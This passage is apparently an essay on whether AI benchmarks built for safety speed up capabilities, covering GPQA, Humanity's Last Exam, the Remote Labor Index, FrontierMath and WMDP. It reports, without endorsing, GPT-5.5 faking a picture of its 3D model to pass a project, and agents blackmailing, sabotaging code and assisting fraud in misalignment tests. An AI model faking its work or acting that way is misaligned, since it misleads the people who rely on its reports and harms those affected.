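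People still choose the benchmarks, and they can reserve their own time for problems that have no benchmark. Wen and colleagues hope that automation will free researchers for this work. Whether it does will depend on developers, who may find it easier to fund a project that quickly produces a rising score.

To show that a gain is real, a developer could finalise the method and then ask an outside group to write new tests that neither the agents nor the developer has seen. Some tests should involve a different mechanism, such as lying on instruction if the agents worked on lying under pressure. The group should compare the winner with a method from the middle of the ranking to see whether the winner's higher score reflects a real improvement. It should also repeat the tests after the model has had further training on other tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not do. If the agents worked on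 auditing, collections of planted faults such as AuditBench could supply known answers.

New scenarios are worth building even for a well-studied problem. A year after the original blackmail experiments, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more ways leading models misbehaved as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting with fraud. A developer who had spent that year only reducing the blackmail rate would not have measured any of them.

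## Do benchmarks built for safety speed up capabilities?

AI agents that can raise a safety score can also raise a capability score, and developers have more reason to use them for capabilities. A benchmark that shows what models can't yet do also gives developers something specific to work on. People who worry about extinction created several well-known capability tests, and those tests may have sped up the dangerous progress they were meant to measure.

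A benchmark can help a developer improve its models even if nobody trains on its questions. Suppose a laboratory is choosing between two training methods, and the resulting models score 91.0% and 91.3% on MMLU. With 14,042 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so the gap could easily be noise. On a harder test with 2,500 questions, the same models score 20% and 24%. The standard error is now about 0.8 points, a fifth of the gap, so the laboratory knows which method to keep. A company that wants to advertise a high score also has a reason to fund whatever raises it.

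### A rule against side effects

In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside say that safety research should not make models more capable as a side effect. They call this principle "minimal capabilities externalities" and make it one of their three pillars. They recommend measuring how a new safety method affects both the safety score and ordinary capability scores, such as accuracy on ImageNet.

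In anomaly detection, for example, more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at spotting unfamiliar images. By the trend Hendrycks and Woodside plotted, a classifier with perfect accuracy would still score only about 88% on the usual detection metric, where random guessing scores 50%. They count a method as differential progress only if it beats this trend.

Hendrycks applied the rule to each problem on his list for people worried about extinction. The rule easily allows teaching models to avoid power, because this restricts what they can do. He chose honesty over truthfulness because a model can become more truthful just by learning more facts. He thinks research on moral decisions should use a model's existing understanding of the world without trying to improve it. AI that does moral philosophy is a harder case. He wants it to be superhuman at philosophy but not at research in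 general, and admits that badly directed work on it could add a lot to capabilities.

Hendrycks and Woodside also accept that companies may release safer systems sooner, which could cause danger earlier. They consider this effect small. A rule strict enough to forbid any work with this effect would also forbid discussing the risk of extinction from AI, since that draws attention and perhaps investment to AI.

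No test of general capability could satisfy their rule if people tried to raise its score, because a higher score means a more capable model. The problem is worse if, as they argue in *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, progress follows well-defined metrics. A good capability benchmark should then speed up capabilities, just as a good safety benchmark speeds up safety. They could reply that the effects needn't be equal. Few people work on aversion to power, so one benchmark might double the effort. A new capability benchmark might add little, because thousands of people already work on capabilities and have plenty of other tests.

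### What happened to GPQA

Researchers created GPQA to study how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but they had little control over how others used it. It consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. A supervisor who can't look up the answer has to rely on an AI system's help, and researchers can check whether that help was misleading by using an answer key written by experts.

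GPQA's questions were written for safety research, but developers adopted them as a standard measure of capability because they were hard, multiple-choice and quick to mark. Ren and colleagues found that GPQA scores closely followed general capability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a widely used selection of the questions, which put it in second place. When refusals by its safeguards counted as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank to 94th, so a developer's caution could lower its model's ranking.

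The testing company Artificial Analysis has since moved GPQA Diamond to the list of legacy evaluations in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which also includes versions of MMLU and MATH, two capability tests that Hendrycks led. GPQA's popularity doesn't show that it made models better at science, because developers wanted that anyway and GPQA may have changed only how they measured their success.

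### An exam that models had to fail

Humanity's Last Exam was a capability test from the start. Hendrycks has said he got the idea from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing tests such as MMLU were too easy, according to Wikipedia's article on the exam. The Center for AI Safety built the exam with Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed, attracted partly by $500,000 in prizes. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts to submit a question yielded about 13,000 for human review, and 2,500 made it into the public exam.

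The six models that could take the whole exam, including its image questions, scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, and by August Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed a best score of 55.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 74.2%, but that model could use tools, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

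Scores rose very quickly, but no faster than the organisers had thought plausible, so there is no sign that the exam caused an unexpected jump. Their forecast is an imperfect baseline because it relied on how fast models had mastered earlier benchmarks, which developers may also have been trying to beat. The selection of questions probably also contributed to the early rise. The organisers had removed most questions that certain models could answer, so a new model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would have scored higher.

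### From 2.5% to 41.3%

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the same two organisations, tests whether AI agents can do paid work. It contains 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects that pass.

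The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%, or about six projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 that November.

Some of the rise to July came from a better test setup, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. A separate critic agent now opened the files, compared them with the client's brief and sent the work back for correction until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models. This setup is itself a small gain in capability, since a business could use it to automate its own work.

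Fable 5.2's result on the index might be a sign of targeted training. It scored nearly twice as high as the next model in Anthropic's comparison, which had 21.3%. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% against 61.8% for the next model on one measure, and came second on the other. If it had simply become better at office work, its leads on the two tests might have been more similar. But the index includes a lot of visual design, at which Fable 5.2 may have improved more, and Anthropic ran it at high effort, so the scores alone can't show whether the training was targeted.

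The index would be hard to train against because it needs human judges. 新智元 reports that when the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that in one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its crude 3D model. A developer who trained agents against a judge that missed such tricks would partly be training them to fake their work. The center's guide advises against human judges, but the inconvenience of using them may be an advantage for a capability test.

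### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists large donations from Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety research, but OpenAI provided most of the money for FrontierMath. The public learned this only in December, when OpenAI unveiled its model o3, according to Fortune (2025). o3 had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2.0%.

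More than 60 mathematicians helped write the FrontierMath problems without knowing about OpenAI's role, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. An Epoch AI contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that most contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private and only Epoch AI to run the test.

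Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was holding back for independent tests. Epoch AI could test any company's models, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose the funding publicly, but admitted that the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for their work.

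The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which means testing models on them without training on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Both accounts could be true, and validation alone could help a developer choose between training methods. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but couldn't vouch for it before the independent test. There is no public evidence that FrontierMath made o3 better at mathematics, but contributors who would have refused to help OpenAI improve its models had no chance to refuse.

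### Would developers have built them anyway?

OpenAI was willing to pay for FrontierMath, which supports a common defence of capability benchmarks, that developers would get them from somebody anyway. Artificial Analysis now ranks models on nine tests, and a selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam counts for only 10% of the score. But even if a substitute was coming, a safety group may have given developers a useful test earlier. If a company would have built a similar test six months later, the harm is whatever developers gained from having it for those six months.

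Defenders also argue that public measurement warns governments and researchers. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to help policymakers and the public prepare for automation, and Phan and colleagues wanted to inform discussion of risks and regulation. People do notice the scores. For example, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* both cited the July results on the Remote Labor Index as evidence of rapid progress.

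However, a warning helps only if somebody acts on it in time. A developer can start using a new benchmark immediately, while a government may need years to pass a law. The first result on the Remote Labor Index could also have reassured people, since agents failed almost every project. The benchmark became a warning when the score started to rise.

### When a better score means knowing less

WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, largely avoids the problem. A developer can improve a model's safety score by removing dangerous knowledge from it, but not by making it generally more capable.

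But the same questions, scored in the usual way, measure a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects. xAI reported its WMDP results this way. Someone who wanted a model to help make weapons could use WMDP to choose between training methods, as other developers use MMLU. Still, WMDP is much less likely than the Remote Labor Index to speed up the capability it measures, because few developers want a more dangerous model, while nearly all want one that can do more paid work.

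### Finding out whether a benchmark is a target

Developers could resolve much of the disagreement by disclosing whether they trained on each benchmark's questions or on tasks made to resemble them, and whether its score influenced their choice of training method.

Outsiders could look for indirect evidence. Mazeika and colleagues considered 43 categories of freelance work for the Remote Labor Index, but the final version covers only 23. Researchers could collect projects from the other 20 and test the best agents of October 2025 and current ones on both groups. If agents improved from 2% to 40% on the covered categories but only to 25% on the others, the extra 15 points would suggest that developers had aimed at the index. Equal gains would suggest that the index had mostly recorded general progress, unless it had prompted developers to work on freelance tasks of every kind. The researchers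 would have to match projects for difficulty, since some categories may have dropped out because their projects were hard to judge.

Keeping a benchmark's questions private does more to keep scores accurate than to stop developers from trying to raise them. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, so developers can't simply train on them. Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set, which can expose a model that has memorised the public questions. But a developer can still buy similar freelance projects to train on, or use reported scores to decide which training method works best.

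Delaying a benchmark's release might slow developers down more. A safety group could show its results to governments first and publish the test a year later. It could also announce only whether a model had passed some threshold, which would give developers less guidance than an exact score. But outside researchers couldn't check the test in the meantime, and the public would have to take the group's warnings on trust.

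A group with several new benchmarks could find out whether delaying publication slows capabilities by choosing at random which to publish immediately and which to hold back for a year. It would then test the latest models on fresh questions about the same skills. If models had improved more on the skills covered by the published benchmarks, that would be direct evidence that publishing a benchmark speeds up capabilities.
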